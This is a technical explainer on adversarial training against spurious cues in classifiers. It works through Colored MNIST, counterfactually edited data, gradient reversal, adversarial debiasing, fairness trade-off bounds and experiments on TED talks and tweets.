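# Two-player adversarial training against spurious cues: how it is set up, and when it converges

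## Spurious cues, near-matched counterparts and two-player objectives

Adversarial training against spurious cues is a family of machine-learning methods for classifiers that reach the right answer for the wrong reason. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign a label y to an input x, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the classifier can score well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. These methods add a second learning program, the adversary, whose goal opposes the classifier's. The aim is to make a classifier that relies on grass do badly during training, before it is released.

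The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Accordingly, a spurious cue, written s, is a property that predicts the label in the training data but not in all the conditions where people will use the classifier. A core feature predicts the label in all of those conditions. Both definitions depend on the intended use. If the classifier only had to sort one photo archive where grass predicted cows, grass would be a good feature.

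We cannot tell from the pooled training data which properties are spurious. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, argue that standard statistical learning has no concept for distinguishing spurious properties from others. They borrow one from causality, in which a property is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. Someone has to supply the information about which properties are spurious, as labels for the cue, separate data sources or edited examples.

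### Colored MNIST, worked through

Arjovsky and colleagues built a toy dataset, Colored MNIST, in which one can calculate exactly how much a cue helps predict the label. They made it in four steps from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits.

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label y, which the classifier has to predict.
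3. Pick the colour that matches y (red for 1, green for 0), then switch to the other colour with probability p.
4. Set p to 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

An environment is a data source with its own strength of spurious correlation. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three, because of the flips in step 2. The first two rows below follow from the recipe, and Arjovsky and colleagues measured the other two on small neural networks.

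| Classifier | Accuracy in training (both environments pooled) | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the shape | 75% | 75% |
| Reads only the colour | 85% | 10% |
| Ordinary training on coloured images | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Even the best possible classifier for the pooled training data always predicts the label indicated by the colour, and uses the shape only to adjust its confidence. When shape and colour indicate the same label, that label is correct about 94% of the time. When they disagree, the odds favour the colour by 0.85 × 0.25 to 0.15 × 0.75, or 17 to 9.

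Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the pooled data. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The average loss is 0.56 for a classifier that uses only shape, 0.42 for one that uses only colour, and 0.35 for one that uses both. Nothing in this objective favours shape over colour, and more data would not change that.

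The measured 87.4% exceeds the 85% that a general rule can achieve at best on this mixture, so the network must have memorised some of the random noise in its training images. At test it beat a classifier that uses only colour by seven points, so it followed the shape on some images, but it did far worse than random guessing. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, list similar figures of 16.1% for ordinary training and 73.1% for greyscale images.

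Splitting the data into groups, one for each combination of label and cue, reveals the failure even without a test environment. The four groups in Colored MNIST are red 1s, red 0s, green 1s and green 0s. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. A classifier that uses only colour gets every red 1 right and every green 1 wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%, although its average training accuracy is 85%. A classifier that uses only shape gets 75% in each group.

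Colored MNIST is harsh in that its cue is designed to predict the training labels better than the core feature does. An animal's shape, by contrast, should identify it almost perfectly, yet networks often rely on the background. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that spurious cues are often simpler to detect, and that training tends to prefer the simplest solution that fits. Waterbirds-100 tests roughly this situation. In its training images, every waterbird appears in front of water and every landbird in front of land, so bird and background predict the label equally well. In a comparison by Surner and colleagues, ordinary training reaches a worst-group accuracy of 37.9% on this dataset.

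### Near-matched counterparts

A near-matched counterpart is an example that resembles a given one in nearly everything except the property that decides the label. Kaushik and colleagues collected thousands of them by paying crowd workers to edit texts. One film review called *Election* "a highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating thriller-drama". The edited version called it a "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing" thriller-drama, which changed the label from positive to negative but kept the genre the same.

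Such pairs help because a classifier can only beat chance on them by using something in which the two texts differ. Let c be the part that both texts share. A classifier that uses only c must give both texts the same answer, and since their labels differ, it gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy on such pairs is therefore 50% whatever c contains. Its lowest possible cross-entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69 per example, which it reaches by giving each label a probability of one half, as it would with no input at all.

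Kaushik and colleagues observed this. Simple linear classifiers trained on the original reviews relied on "romantic" to predict a positive label and "horror" to predict a negative one. Editors had no reason to change those words, so in the combined data each appeared about equally often with both labels and no longer predicted either. A small recurrent network trained on original reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on edited ones. Training on both kinds raised its score on edited reviews to 92.0%. Without the edited training data, BERT, a pretrained language model of the time, dropped much less, from 87.4% on original reviews to 82.2% on edited ones.

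Their second task shows the conflict between labels more directly. In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. A network that saw only the hypotheses, and so could not do the task as intended, scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs. It scored 44.0% after training on a set of the same size in which many hypotheses appeared more than once, with different premises and labels. Trained only on edited pairs, it scored 32.4%, slightly below the 34.7% that comes from always predicting the most common label.

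The argument covers only examples that have a counterpart, and in the rest of the data the cue still predicts the label. When Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 19,000 original reviews and 1,700 edited ones, it reached 76.2% accuracy on edited reviews, compared with 87.3% when it trained on 1,700 of each. Editing also leaves traces. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that detects the editing could in principle still use the cue but reverse its meaning in edited texts, treating "horror" as negative in an original and positive in an edited review.

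Human editing also takes time, about five minutes a review. Language models now do much of this work. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a language model propose a minimal edit, then checks whether a classifier's prediction changes to the desired label. If it does not, the language model receives feedback and tries again. Depending on the model and the kind of feedback, 96% to 100% of the edited film reviews flipped the prediction, but only 44% to 66% of the edited premises in inference pairs did.

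However, if the classifier relies on a spurious cue, an edit that changes only the cue will flip the prediction and pass the check without changing the correct label. The result is not a near-matched counterpart. It is closer to an invariance pair, which is two examples that differ only in the spurious cue and therefore have the same correct label. The same digit in red and in green is an invariance pair, and so is the same sentence about a doctor with "he" and with "she". A classifier learns what to ignore from invariance pairs and what to attend to from near-matched counterparts.

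Current work on language models uses both lessons. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers so that the chatbot can train on the scores. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how such models come to rely on length and formatting. Its method trains them on pairs of answers in which a language model has improved or damaged one real quality, such as factual accuracy. It also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answer suits the question and only superficial differences remain. The method doesn't require anyone to list the spurious cues in advance.

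### Two players, one objective

In all these examples, the difficult data exists before training starts. In a game, the difficulty depends on what the classifier has learned so far. We can divide the classifier into an encoder, which turns the input x into a list of numbers z called features, and a classifier head, which predicts the label y from z. A probe is a new classifier that researchers train on the frozen features after the game ends, to test whether the features still contain the cue.

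The general objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\omega}\;V(\theta,\omega).$$

Here θ stands for the parameters of the classifier, meaning encoder and head together, and ω for whatever the adversary controls. The classifier adjusts θ to make V small, the adversary adjusts ω to make V large, and neither can touch the other's parameters. In many cases V is simply the classifier's loss on data that the adversary has chosen or altered. If the adversary instead tries to predict the cue from the features, the objective becomes

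$$V(\theta,\omega)=L_{\text{label}}(\theta)-\lambda\,L_{\text{cue}}(\theta,\omega),$$

where the two terms are the classifier's loss on the label and the adversary's loss on the cue. The adversary raises V by predicting the cue well. The encoder lowers V by keeping the label predictable and the cue unpredictable. The number λ, the adversary weight, sets how strongly the adversary's loss counts in the encoder's training, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training back.

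A best response is the best choice a player can make while the other player's choice stays fixed. A saddle point is a pair (θ\*, ω\*) in which each choice is a best response to the other:

$$V(\theta^*,\omega)\;\le\;V(\theta^*,\omega^*)\;\le\;V(\theta,\omega^*)\quad\text{for all }\theta,\omega.$$

The left inequality means that the adversary cannot gain by changing only its own strategy, and the right inequality means the same for the classifier. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) uses the same pair of inequalities.

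A saddle point may not exist. Suppose the classifier picks θ and the adversary picks ω, both from 0 to 1, with the classifier trying to minimize V = (θ − ω)² and the adversary trying to maximize it. If the classifier commits first, its best choice is ½, which gives V = ¼. If the adversary commits first, the classifier copies its number and V = 0. No pair of numbers is stable, because the classifier can lower V whenever the numbers differ, and the adversary can raise it whenever they match. The minimax problem therefore has a solution, θ = ½, even though the game has no saddle point.

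Nash equilibrium is a broader concept than a saddle point and applies to games in which each player has its own payoff. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) define it for any number of players in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and the Nash equilibria are the saddle points of a single function V. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not cancel.

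*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) gives an example of a general-sum game. One network, the checker, judges the steps of mathematical solutions, and another, the generator, tries to corrupt correct steps without the checker detecting it. The checker gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator gets +1 if a corrupted step passes, 0 if the checker catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The payoffs add up to 0 when a corrupted step passes and to 1 when the checker catches it. If the generator leaves a step correct and the checker rejects it, both get −1, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

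The standard way to train both players is gradient descent-ascent, in which the classifier takes small steps down the gradient of V and the adversary takes small steps up it, at the same time or in turn. The parameters may circle an equilibrium without reaching it, so theorists distinguish convergence of the parameters' average over training from last-iterate convergence, in which the current parameters settle.

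### The template, and four kinds of adversary

Most of this set-up goes back to generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 to produce artificial samples, such as images, that resemble real ones. A generator G turns random noise u into a sample, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample is real:

$$\min_{G}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{u}[\log(1-D(G(u)))].$$

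For a fixed generator, the discriminator's best response at a point x is p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)), where p_data and p_gen are the densities of real and generated samples. When the two distributions match, this ratio is ½ everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance. The discriminator becomes an adversary that detects a spurious cue, such as colour, if it receives the encoder's features instead of a sample and predicts "red or green" instead of "real or generated".

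*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) explains that the zero-sum version of the template trains poorly because the generator's gradient vanishes when the discriminator confidently rejects its samples. Practitioners therefore often have the generator maximise log D(G(u)) instead, which means the game is no longer zero-sum. The tutorial also notes that the 2014 proof of convergence assumes the players can update their functions directly, so it does not cover real networks, which update parameters.

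Against spurious cues, an adversary can control four different things:

- It can control a reading of the features, predicting the cue from z while the encoder trains to make that prediction fail, usually through gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient on its way back to the encoder.
- It can control the counterparts, producing near-copies of the target that lack what defines it, which the classifier then has to tell from the real thing.
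- It can control the visible part of the input, selecting the words or pixels that are most likely to mislead the classifier.
- It can control the weights on the data, shifting them towards the groups or environments where the classifier's loss is highest.

None of these is what "adversarial training" most often means. In norm-bounded adversarial training, the adversary adds to each input the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, subject to a limit ε on its size:

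$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big],$$

where f_θ(x) is the classifier's output and ℓ its loss. Juneja and colleagues cite work by Madry and colleagues from 2017 as the precedent, and it is a zero-sum game like the original generative adversarial network. But the limit ε exists to keep the change too small to alter what the image shows, and a spurious cue can be as large as a whole background. Turning a red digit green changes every pixel of the stroke by its full brightness, far outside any such limit. A classifier that reads only the colour could pass norm-bounded training with ease and still score 10% on the Colored MNIST test.

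## An adversary that reads the cue from the classifier's features

Adversaries that read a network's features come from a related problem called domain adaptation. A classifier trains on labelled examples from one domain, such as film reviews, and has to work in another, such as book reviews, for which it has only unlabelled examples. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky proposed an adversary for this in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues added a theoretical justification and many more experiments in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). Their adversary guesses the domain from the features, and the encoder learns features that make the adversary guess badly. To use the method against a spurious cue, we have the adversary guess the cue instead of the domain. This normally requires someone to label the cue in the training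 data.

### Gradient reversal, step by step

The network has an encoder with parameters θ_e, a classifier head with parameters θ_h and an adversary with parameters ω. One training step runs as follows.

1. The encoder turns a batch of inputs into features z, and both the head and the adversary receive the same z.
2. The head predicts the label, which gives the loss L_label. The adversary predicts the cue, which gives L_cue.
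3. Backpropagation computes how each loss would change with the parameters of the part that produced it, and how it would change with z.
4. The head's gradient passes back into the encoder unchanged. The adversary's gradient first goes through a reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ.
5. All three parts take an ordinary step down the gradient that has reached them.

With learning rate μ, the updates are

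$$\theta_e\leftarrow\theta_e-\mu\Big(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial\theta_e}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{cue}}}{\partial\theta_e}\Big),\qquad \theta_h\leftarrow\theta_h-\mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial\theta_h},\qquad \omega\leftarrow\omega-\mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{cue}}}{\partial\omega}.$$

Ganin and colleagues' equations also scale the adversary's step by λ, which makes the procedure exactly gradient descent-ascent on the objective V = L_label − λL_cue from the previous section. Leaving the factor out only changes the adversary's learning rate.

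The reversal layer has no trainable parameters and leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass, so standard software can train all three parts together. The code adds the adversary's loss to the total loss, and the layer reverses the sign of that loss's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

To see what the encoder learns from this, suppose z is a single number, currently 1, and λ is 1. The head gives label 1 the probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which is about 0.73, and the adversary uses the same function for the probability of "red".

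- If the image is a red 1, both losses have the gradient 0.73 − 1 = −0.27 with respect to z, so both would fall if z grew. After the reversal the two gradients cancel, and the encoder learns nothing from this image.
- If the image is a green 1, the adversary's gradient is +0.73, which the layer turns into −0.73. Together with the head's −0.27 this makes −1, and the encoder raises z.

So in this case the encoder learns only from the image in which colour and label disagree.

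Ganin and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons of 150 labelled points each. The target domain contained the same shapes, rotated by 35 degrees and without labels. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the original points accurately but misclassified some of the rotated ones. The network trained with the adversary, at λ = 6, classified both sets perfectly.

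Recent papers still use the layer in much the same form. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses it to hide demographic attributes in a text classifier's features. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) attaches a three-layer adversary that predicts gender, with a learning rate five times the encoder's.

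### What the encoder minimises when the adversary is optimal

We can work out what the game asks of the encoder if the adversary always plays its best response. Let π be the share of examples with cue s = 1, and let p₁(z) and p₀(z) be the densities of the features for the two cue values. If the adversary gives s = 1 the probability q(z), its average loss is

$$L_{\text{cue}}=-\int\Big[\pi p_1(z)\log q(z)+(1-\pi)p_0(z)\log(1-q(z))\Big]dz.$$

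An unrestricted adversary can choose q separately at every z. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q^*(z)=\frac{\pi p_1(z)}{\pi p_1(z)+(1-\pi)p_0(z)},$$

which is the true probability of s = 1 given z. For π = ½ it is the same ratio as the best discriminator's in a generative adversarial network. Putting q\* back into the loss gives the conditional entropy H(s|z), the uncertainty about the cue that remains once we know the features. This equals H(s) − I(s;z), where I(s;z) is the mutual information between cue and features. The objective becomes

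$$V=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,I(s;z)-\lambda H(s).$$

The encoder cannot change H(s), which depends only on how common the cue is in the data. It therefore minimises the label loss plus λ times the mutual information, which we can also write as a divergence:

$$I(s;z)=\pi\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,m)+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\pi p_1+(1-\pi)p_0.$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. When both cue values are equally common, the sum is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p₁ and p₀. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and log 2 if they do not overlap.

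A real adversary is weaker than q\*, so its loss is higher than H(s|z) and the encoder's penalty is too small. The encoder can then defeat the adversary while its features still contain the cue, which a probe may later recover. A very good adversary early in training causes the opposite problem. If the two distributions do not overlap, the divergence stays at log 2 under small changes to the encoder, which then gets no useful gradient. Ganin and colleagues note that the usual fix for generative adversarial networks would work here too.

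### The bound on target error, and the term that training ignores

The theoretical case for domain-adversarial training rests on a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. It bounds the error R_T on the new (target) domain in terms of the error R_S on the labelled (source) domain. For every classifier η in a class H,

$$R_T(\eta)\;\le\;R_S(\eta)+d_{\mathcal H}(S,T)+\beta+C,$$

with high probability over the choice of samples. The term C shrinks as the samples grow. The divergence d_H is twice the largest difference, over all classifiers in H, between the share of source examples and the share of target examples that the classifier labels 1. We can estimate it by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. If that classifier has error rate ε, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for a coin flip and 2 for perfect separation. This is roughly the job of the adversary.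 For the guarantee to hold, Ganin and colleagues add, the adversary must be able to represent every function that the head can.

The remaining term, β, is at least as large as the smallest total error that any single classifier in H can achieve across the two domains. Training reduces R_S and d_H but does not measure β, since that would require labels from the target domain. Ignoring β can do harm because it is not a constant. The head works on features, so β depends on the encoder, and changes to the encoder can increase it.

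In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct a case in which matching the two domains' features can produce the worst possible target error. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and have label 1 if they are above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and have label 1 if they are below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 3/2" classifies both domains perfectly. Suppose the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no adversary can tell them apart. However, label 1 belongs to the upper half of the interval in the source domain and to the lower half in the target domain. Whatever a classifier predicts at a given point, it is wrong in exactly one domain. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1,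 and a classifier that is perfect on the source domain gets every target example wrong.

This failure is easier to notice with a spurious cue than in domain adaptation, because we usually have labels for both red and green training images. A head that failed on all the green ones would have a high label loss.

### An adversary that reads the prediction

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) connect the adversary to the classifier's output instead of its features. The adversary tries to infer a protected attribute, such as sex, from the predicted probabilities. It receives probabilities because a hard 0-or-1 decision would not pass gradients back. They call the method adversarial debiasing.

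An adversary that reads the classifier's features imposes a stricter requirement than one that reads only its output. If the features contain no information about the cue, then no head's predictions can contain any. But a head may not use a cue that the features still contain, and a new head trained later on the same features could make predictions depend on the cue again.

Their update also differs from plain gradient reversal. Let g be the gradient of the label loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the classifier's parameters. The classifier steps against the direction

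$$g-\operatorname{proj}_h g-\alpha h,$$

where α plays the part of λ and proj_h g is the component of g that lies along h. Without the middle term, a step can help the adversary even though αh pushes the other way. Take g = (2, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = ¼, and measure changes per unit of learning rate for small steps:

- Without the projection, the parameters move by (−1.75, −1). The label loss falls by 4.5, but the adversary's loss also falls, by 1.75.
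- With the projection, (2, 0) drops out of g and the parameters move by (0.25, −1). The adversary's loss rises by 0.25, and the label loss falls by only 0.5.

The projection guarantees that a sufficiently small step never helps the adversary, but it slows the classifier's progress on its own task. In this example, any α above ½ would increase the label loss. The formula also removes the component along h when g and h point in opposite directions, even though learning the label would then hurt the adversary anyway.

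Zhang and colleagues prove that if both players converge, the adversary's final weights do no better than weights that ignore the prediction. The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights and concave in the classifier's, and they acknowledge that neural networks rarely satisfy this. They also prove that the prediction is independent of the attribute if an optimal adversary can do no better than guess from the attribute's overall frequencies. In practice, they found the method "hard to get right and often touchy".

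### What the adversary should fail to predict

So far the adversary's failure has meant that features or predictions are independent of the cue. Requiring this independence can rule out a perfect classifier, for example on a set of 200 images with balanced labels where the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time.

| | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 90 | 10 |
| Green | 10 | 90 |

If predictions are independent of colour, the classifier must predict label 1 for the same number k of red images as of green ones. There are 90 red 1s and 10 green 1s, so it makes at least |90 − k| errors on the red images and at least |k − 10| on the green ones. The total is at least 80 for every k, so at most 120 of the 200 predictions (60%) are correct.

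To reach the 60% with k = 50, the classifier has to correctly classify all 20 images whose colour and label disagree, and misclassify 80 of the other 180. It cannot pick out those 80 without knowing the colour. A classifier that ignores the colour predicts 1 with some probability a when the true label is 1 and with probability b when it is 0. Its rate of 1s is 0.9a + 0.1b on red images and 0.1a + 0.9b on green ones. To satisfy this adversary, the two rates must be equal, which requires a = b. The classifier then ignores the label as well, and its accuracy is 50%.

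The same thing happened in a toy experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The inputs were a person's group r, which is 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u that averages 1 higher in group 1. Ordinary logistic regression gave both inputs a weight of 0.7. With the adversary, the weights became 0.6 for u and −0.6 for r, so the model used r to subtract the group's effect on u. This is a success if the goal is equal rates of positive predictions, but not if the goal is a classifier that does not use r.

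Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if predictions are independent of the group, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of label 1 in each group). In the example the base rates are 0.9 and 0.1, so the error rates add up to at least 0.8 and average at least 0.4. The proof is a general form of the counting argument above. By the same argument, if the two groups' rates of predicted 1s may differ by up to d, the limit on accuracy rises to 0.6 + d/2, so perfect accuracy needs d = 0.8.

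In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, the colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, so a classifier whose predictions are independent of the colour can be correct at most 65% of the time. The shape-only classifier that we want is correct 75% of the time, so its predictions are not independent of the colour, and an adversary that reads the colour from the features would push the encoder away from it.

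For the features themselves, Zhao and colleagues have a lower bound on the two domains' error rates ε_S and ε_T:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2.$$

Here d_JS is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence (with base-2 logarithms), first between the label distributions and then between the feature distributions. The bound applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. If we treat red and green as the two domains and align their features perfectly, the error rates must total at least 0.27, which limits accuracy to about 87%. This limit is looser than 60%, but the bound relates the error to the divergence that training reduces. Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images with different digit frequencies. Accuracy on the target collection rose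 in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source collection kept rising.

The example does allow 100% accuracy under a different condition, which is that predictions are independent of the cue given the label. A perfect classifier predicts 1 for every image with true label 1 and 0 for every image with true label 0, so whether an image is red or green makes no difference once its label is fixed.

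To enforce it, Zhang and colleagues give the adversary the true label as a second input. The adversary can then predict the cue from the label alone, and the features help it only if they contain further information about the cue. By the derivation above, the penalty for an adversary that reads the features changes from λI(s;z) to λI(s;z|y). If the features contain only the true label, the first penalty is 0.37λ in the 90% example and the second is 0.

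Fairness researchers call the first condition demographic parity and the second equalised odds. Zhang and colleagues tested equalised odds on census records, where a logistic regression predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and the adversary is trained to infer the person's sex.

| Error rate | Women, ordinary training | Women, with adversary | Men, ordinary training | Men, with adversary |
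|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negatives | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The differences between the sexes nearly vanished, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But much of the equality came from more false positives among women and more false negatives among men.

Conditioning on the label is harder in domain adaptation, where the target labels are missing. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), a reply to the lower bound, still conditions on the label. It calls methods that align all features at once "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. In fairness research, *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) treats equal error rates across groups as another condition that a perfect classifier can meet.

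### Tests of conditional adversaries

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues proved in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) that the optimal classifier satisfies the conditional version and violates the unconditional one. Their proof covers linear relationships and a cue that depends on the label's true source in the training data but not at test. They also trained small networks on images of 8 by 8 pixels in which every cross was green and every square violet. In the test images, shape and colour were independent. The table gives test accuracy when the label is the shape and when it is the colour, averaged over 100 random initialisations.

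| Method | Label is the shape | Label is the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| Adversary of Zhang and colleagues | 73.6% | 83.7% |
| The same, also given the label | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Maximum correlation, unconditional | 75.7% | 80.7% |
| Maximum correlation, given the label | 85.4% | 86.7% |

In the last two rows, networks are trained to find the strongest correlation between features and cue, and the encoder is trained to reduce it. Conditioning on the label improved this method by 10 and 6 points. But the label-aware adversary of Zhang and colleagues did worse than ordinary training in both tests, so conditioning alone does not explain this method's success. The comparison favours the methods of Reimers and colleagues, because they tuned the settings of their own methods but took those of the competing methods from the original papers.

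They repeated the comparison on photographs of cats and dogs with light or dark fur, using a direct statistical measure of dependence in place of an adversary. With 90% of dogs dark and 90% of cats light in training, test accuracy was 77.3% for ordinary training, 75.7% with the unconditional penalty and 79.1% with the conditional one. When all dogs were dark and all cats light, the three methods scored around 61%, within about a point of one another. Conditioning cannot help in that case because fur colour never varies within a class, so an adversary has nothing to predict.

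Another way to condition on the class is to train the adversary on only one class. In *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, Adeli, Zhao and colleagues tried to detect HIV infection from brain scans of 122 patients and 223 healthy people. The patients averaged 51 years old and the healthy people 45, so a network could use signs of ageing as a shortcut. The adversary predicted age only for the healthy people, because HIV may itself change how the brain ages. Its score was the squared correlation between predicted and true age. With squared error, the encoder could have raised the adversary's loss without limit by shifting all the predicted ages, while removing no information about age.

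Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, rose from 71.6% to 74.2%, and a measure of dependence between features and age fell from 0.21 to 0.05. But a network trained to predict both age and the diagnosis also reached 74.2%, with a dependence of 0.47, so the gain in accuracy is weak evidence that removing age helped.

The conditional version is not always the right one. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the requirement that a prediction should stay the same if we change only the cue, which is what an invariance pair tests. They then ask what this implies for data without such pairs, and the answer depends on what causes what:

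- If the label causes the input, predictions should be independent of the cue given the label. A reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the text of the review, and the film's genre is the cue.
- If the input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links label and cue, predictions should be independent of the cue outright. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and its sentiment is the cue. Books might attract both happier reviewers and more generous voters.

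The two conditions are generally incompatible, so whoever chooses the adversary must first know or guess the causal structure. Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient. Veitch and colleagues point out that it concerns distributions, while the original requirement applies to each example. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that conditional independence implies nothing about how close a classifier comes to meeting that requirement.

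### Topic and gender in TED talks

The limits above follow from the correlation between label and cue, but an adversary can also fail when that correlation is weak, if the classifier needs the same features to predict both. Dayanik and Padó (2021), in *Disentangling Document Topic and Author Gender in Multiple Languages*, found such a case in transcripts of 1,518 TED talks, each available in German, Spanish, French and Turkish. They labelled every talk by topic (science and technology, or other) and by the speaker's gender.

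| | Science and technology | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 524 | 518 |
| Women | 180 | 296 |

They trained two classifiers on top of the language model BERT, one for topic and one for gender, and then added an adversary to each through gradient reversal. The topic classifier's adversary predicted gender, and the gender classifier's predicted topic. They measured bias as the difference in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, between the groups defined by the other attribute. The table shows the scores before and after adding the adversaries, with λ = 1 for topic and λ = 0.2 for gender.

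| Language | F1 for topic | Bias by gender | F1 for gender | Bias by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81.2 → 81.2 | 4.0 → 0.4 | 70.8 → 68.0 | 6.0 → 8.4 |
| Spanish | 80.0 → 80.0 | 3.7 → 2.4 | 72.4 → 66.2 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| French | 81.5 → 80.2 | 3.5 → 2.0 | 82.4 → 82.6 | 1.0 → 0.0 |
| Turkish | 80.2 → 78.4 | 4.3 → 3.9 | 70.4 → 66.4 | 8.8 → 4.4 |

Debiasing the topic classifier worked well in German, moderately in Spanish and French, and hardly at all in Turkish. Its F1 barely changed for any λ between 0 and 1, but the gender classifier's F1 fell to about 57 in every language when λ was close to 1. A classifier that always answers "man" gets the same score. Even at λ = 0.2, the gender classifier's F1 fell by 2.8 to 6.2 points in German, Spanish and Turkish, and its bias grew in German.

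The base rates differ too little to explain this collapse. Men gave 74% of the science talks and 64% of the others, a difference of 11 points. Zhao and Gordon's argument implies that a gender classifier could be about 95% accurate even if its predictions were independent of topic.

Dayanik and Padó attribute this to the overlap between the useful features. French speakers often reveal their gender through grammar, as in *je suis née* ("I was born", said by a woman). Turkish does not mark gender at all, and German and Spanish mark it less consistently than French. In these three languages the classifier apparently inferred gender largely from the talk's topic. An adversary that removes the topic therefore removes most of the evidence for gender, while one that removes gender leaves plenty of evidence for the topic. This explanation fits the order in which the classifiers failed as λ rose,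 since the French one failed last. But it did fail, so either the grammatical signs of gender in French were too sparse or the network did not learn to rely on them alone.

### Adversaries at several layers

A single adversary at the end of the encoder receives only the final features. *MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) attaches one to every layer of a language model, on the theory that early layers capture associations between single words and later layers capture subtler stereotypes. The method also needs no labels for the cue, and it works in three steps.

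1. At each layer, a small detector learns to predict whether the main model will classify an example correctly, without seeing the example's label. If the detector is confident that it will, the method flags the example as one that the model probably solves by a shortcut.
2. The method also flags every training example that the main model gets wrong.
3. At each layer, an adversary tries to tell flagged examples from the rest, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to make them look alike.

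One test used 100,000 tweets, with sentiment as the label and the writer's dialect, African American or mainstream US English, as the hidden attribute. Bias was measured as the difference between the two groups' true positive rates, combined over the labels. With BERT, bias fell from 0.243 to 0.137 and accuracy from 77.1% to 76.6%. With RoBERTa, a related model, bias fell from 0.261 to 0.126 and accuracy from 77.9% to 76.3%.

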